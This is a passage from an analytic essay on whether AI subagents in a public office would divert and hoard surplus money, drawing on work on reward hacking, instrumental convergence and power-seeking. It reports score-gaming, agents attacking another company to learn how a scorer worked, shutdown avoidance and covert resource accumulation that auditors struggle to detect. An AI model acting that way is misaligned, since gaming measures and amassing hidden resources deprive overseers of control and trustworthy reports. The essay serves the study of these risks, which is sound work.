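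The roads subagent could try to avoid the veto by promising an equal split. The promise has to be credible, because the roads subagent will gain by breaking it once it controls the machines. Shulman suggested that rival superorganisms could enforce agreements like this by each supplying copies to a joint inspection team, where every member could raise the alarm independently. The team would send only short, public messages, and its members would regularly return to their saved states, so neither side could use the team to learn the other's secrets.

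The subagents could also divide the 100 units first and invest them separately. If smaller funds earn only 8 percent, each subagent has 108 units after ten years. That is less than 130, but neither subagent has to trust the other. Dividing the units this way illustrates Hanson's point that property rights can replace some of the coordination that shared values would provide.

Subagents with directly opposed goals may gain nothing from a larger fund. Suppose each unit spent on roads harms the parks subagent as much as it helps the roads subagent, and spending on parks does the reverse. Splitting 259 units equally then leaves each no better off than spending nothing, because the benefit and harm cancel out, so neither has a reason to wait for the fund to grow.

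### Improving the score

The council can't inspect every road, so it may judge its office by something easier to count, such as the number of complaints. If the office's AI has learned in training to reduce complaints, it will spend the surplus on whatever reduces them at the lowest cost. Repairing 1,000 potholes might cost €2 million and prevent 1,000 complaints, while a longer complaints form might cost €50,000 and deter just as many people from complaining. With €2 million to spend, the office would lengthen the form and have €1.95 million left.

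*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a similar case from AI research. Researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

Thorstad thinks this problem may shrink as AI systems get better at understanding what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue a high score instead. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside evaluators concluded that OpenAI's test agents had attacked another company mainly to learn how an automated scorer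 worked.

An agent that chases a score doesn't consume anything in the ordinary sense, but it can cost the council as much money as a thief would. Whether the office becomes more powerful depends on what a good score brings. If the council gives larger budgets to offices with few complaints, the office can grow while the roads get worse. If complaints fall to zero, the score can't improve any further, and the rest of the surplus has to go somewhere else.

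Different scores can also set subagents against each other, even if they are copies of the same model. If the council judges the bridge planner by bridges and the pothole crew's manager by potholes, each has a reason to spend the surplus on raising its own score.

### Keeping a reserve

Money can be useful to an AI that doesn't value it for its own sake. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to improve itself and gather resources. His example in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that only wants to play chess well. The robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to do so early, because it can then use the resources for longer and keep others from getting them first.

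*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the world into regions. The agent gives a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the total.

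In this model, extra resources only add to what the agent can do, so they never lower the best total it can reach. The agent therefore takes them, even from a region it is indifferent to, unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of its research, includes the condition that the resources gained must be worth more than those used to extract them. If the roads office doesn't care about a public wood whose timber would sell for €3 million, it has a reason to cut the wood down if doing so costs €1 million, but would leave it alone if the cost were €4 million.

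In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general theorems which imply that most goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose the office can return its €2 million today, or keep it and choose next year whether to spend it on bridges, computers or advertising. If these four outcomes are ranked at random, the best one requires keeping the money in three cases out of four.

Their main example was shutdown, which leaves an agent with no further choices. As Thorstad notes, they only conjectured that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and gave little argument for it.

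### Objections to the case for reserves

Thorstad objects that counting options can prove almost anything. He imagines adding a dreamland to the model, where an agent can do a huge number of harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If the dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that an agent would prefer to go there under most goals.

The office's choice has the same weakness. If returning the money counts as five outcomes, one for each weekday, there are eight outcomes in total, and the best one involves returning the money in five cases out of eight. An office that saw no difference between the weekdays would treat those five as one outcome, but then we can no longer predict what it will do by counting outcomes.

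Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that it doesn't matter what it would do if someone shuffled them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI that found resources useful might likewise refuse to take them if doing so would harm someone else.

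The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that very intelligent agents may prefer to keep their options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that taking power away from people could reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Similarly, a roads office that bankrupts the council sponsoring it won't have a sponsor next year.

Thorstad's objections are mainly about whether AI systems would try to take control from humanity. The diversion argument depends only on the weaker claim that an organization will usually keep and reinvest money it could use. Thorstad himself says that most people pursue money to some degree. His objections therefore weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the prediction that an office of AI subagents would build up savings.

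In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including how likely it can make each one. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If extra money improved an agent's chances of achieving any goal it might have, the agent would almost certainly take it, though Tarsney warns that real resources are rarely so versatile.

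Many options aren't related in this way. Suppose the council's budget debate has ten possible results. With a legal reserve, the office could rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. With a campaign fund, it could raise the chance of any one result to 25 percent and leave each of the others at about 8 percent. An office that would be happy with nine of the ten results should choose the legal reserve, which guarantees a good result, because the campaign fund leaves about an 8 percent chance of the bad one. An office that would be happy with only one result should choose the campaign fund, which gives it a 25 percent chance, compared with about 11 percent under the legal reserve. Which choice gives the office more power therefore depends on what the office wants.

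Tarsney concludes that knowing power is useful helps most in predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of getting almost complete control. It helps less with agents surrounded by powerful rivals, because seeking power is risky for them and closes off other things they want. A roads office with a council, competitors and courts around it is one of these agents, so what it does depends a great deal on its particular goal.

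### Goals with a stopping point

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, extra resources have positive value only if the best plan includes something the agent couldn't do without them. If the office has €82 million and its goal is to repair a fixed list of roads that costs €80 million, the last €2 million adds nothing, so the model gives no reason to accumulate it.

An office whose goal has a clear end may still keep spare money if it is uncertain of reaching that end. Suppose a reserve of €2 million would raise the office's chance of finishing the list from 99 to 99.5 percent, and finishing is worth €100 million to it. The reserve is then worth €500,000 to the office, so it will keep the money if doing so costs nothing.

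A duty to return the surplus can solve this. Suppose the designers make the office count each surplus euro it keeps as a loss of one euro. Keeping the reserve then costs the office €2 million for a benefit of €500,000, so it returns the money. Even a loss of 30 cents per euro would be enough, because keeping the reserve would still cost €600,000.

If the designers penalize the office only for money left in its account, it can avoid the penalty by spending the €2 million on 31 December, as human agencies sometimes do. The penalty must also cover money spent on things the council didn't need, and deciding what the council needed takes judgment.

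LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists goals that limit an AI's growth, such as using as few resources as possible, under "pathological cases". Such goals may well be rare among all the goals an AI could have, but they are common among those people give to public bodies, which often have to complete a fixed programme and return unspent money. MIRI suggests that designers could avoid dangerous behaviour, even from agents with the wrong goals, by deliberately building agents that don't fit the assumptions of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

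It may be difficult to train an AI to have such a goal and keep it. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that came to value the keys too. It collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. Similarly, an office that learned to save during lean years might keep saving when it had nothing left to save for. This would no longer be instrumental accumulation, because the office would want the savings for their own sake. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as developers train systems in a wider range of situations, and he notes that many known examples come from very simple systems.

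### Rents that an AI saves

A human official who diverts money usually spends much of it on his house, holidays and children. An AI subagent might instead save what it diverts.

Carlier and Davidson argue that an AI's wealth and influence would come from rents of this kind. They suggest counting extra computing as the rent, since AI systems probably won't receive wages.

By the growth formula, an organization that earns 10 percent a year and loses a quarter of its return to a member is 37 times its original size after 50 years. If the member is a person who spends everything he takes, that money adds to nobody's power. If the member is an AI that invests what it takes at the same 10 percent, the organization grows just as much, but the AI's fund reaches 80 times the organization's original size. The fund overtakes the organization after about 30 years. Even if the AI took only 5 percent of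 the return, its fund would hold about a fifth of their combined wealth after 50 years.

A human official's private spending limits his own power as well as his organization's. An AI that saved its rent would still slow the organization's growth, but it would also build a second centre of power beside it. Premise 3 would hold because the AI consumed nothing, but premise 4 would fail because the money never reached the collective goal.

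Carlier and Davidson were partly responding to another of Hanson's arguments, that the researcher Paul Christiano's account of AI risk required AI systems to extract implausibly large rents. Christiano told them that ordinary rents would be enough. He said people might become richer in absolute terms by using AI, but AI systems would collectively become rich too, and people's share of influence over the future would shrink. He compared this with China's rise, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to a conflict.

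Economic models can help estimate how much an agent can take, but they don't predict what it will do with the money. As Carlier and Davidson point out, if an employee uses her earnings to buy a gun and shoots her employer, the employer's loss isn't part of her rent.

The models are also a poor guide to the size of AI rents. Rents tend to be larger when a task is complicated and hard to monitor, and smaller when several agents compete for it. AI could raise rents by doing work that people struggle to check, but it is also easy to copy, which could increase competition and lower them. Most models assume that the employer is at least as capable as the agent and that somebody can enforce their contract. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent.

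Auditors checking whether a council's AI office was building its own fund wouldn't find the usual signs of private benefit, such as expensive cars or idle staff. They would have to look for money and computing power that a subagent controlled but had not yet used.
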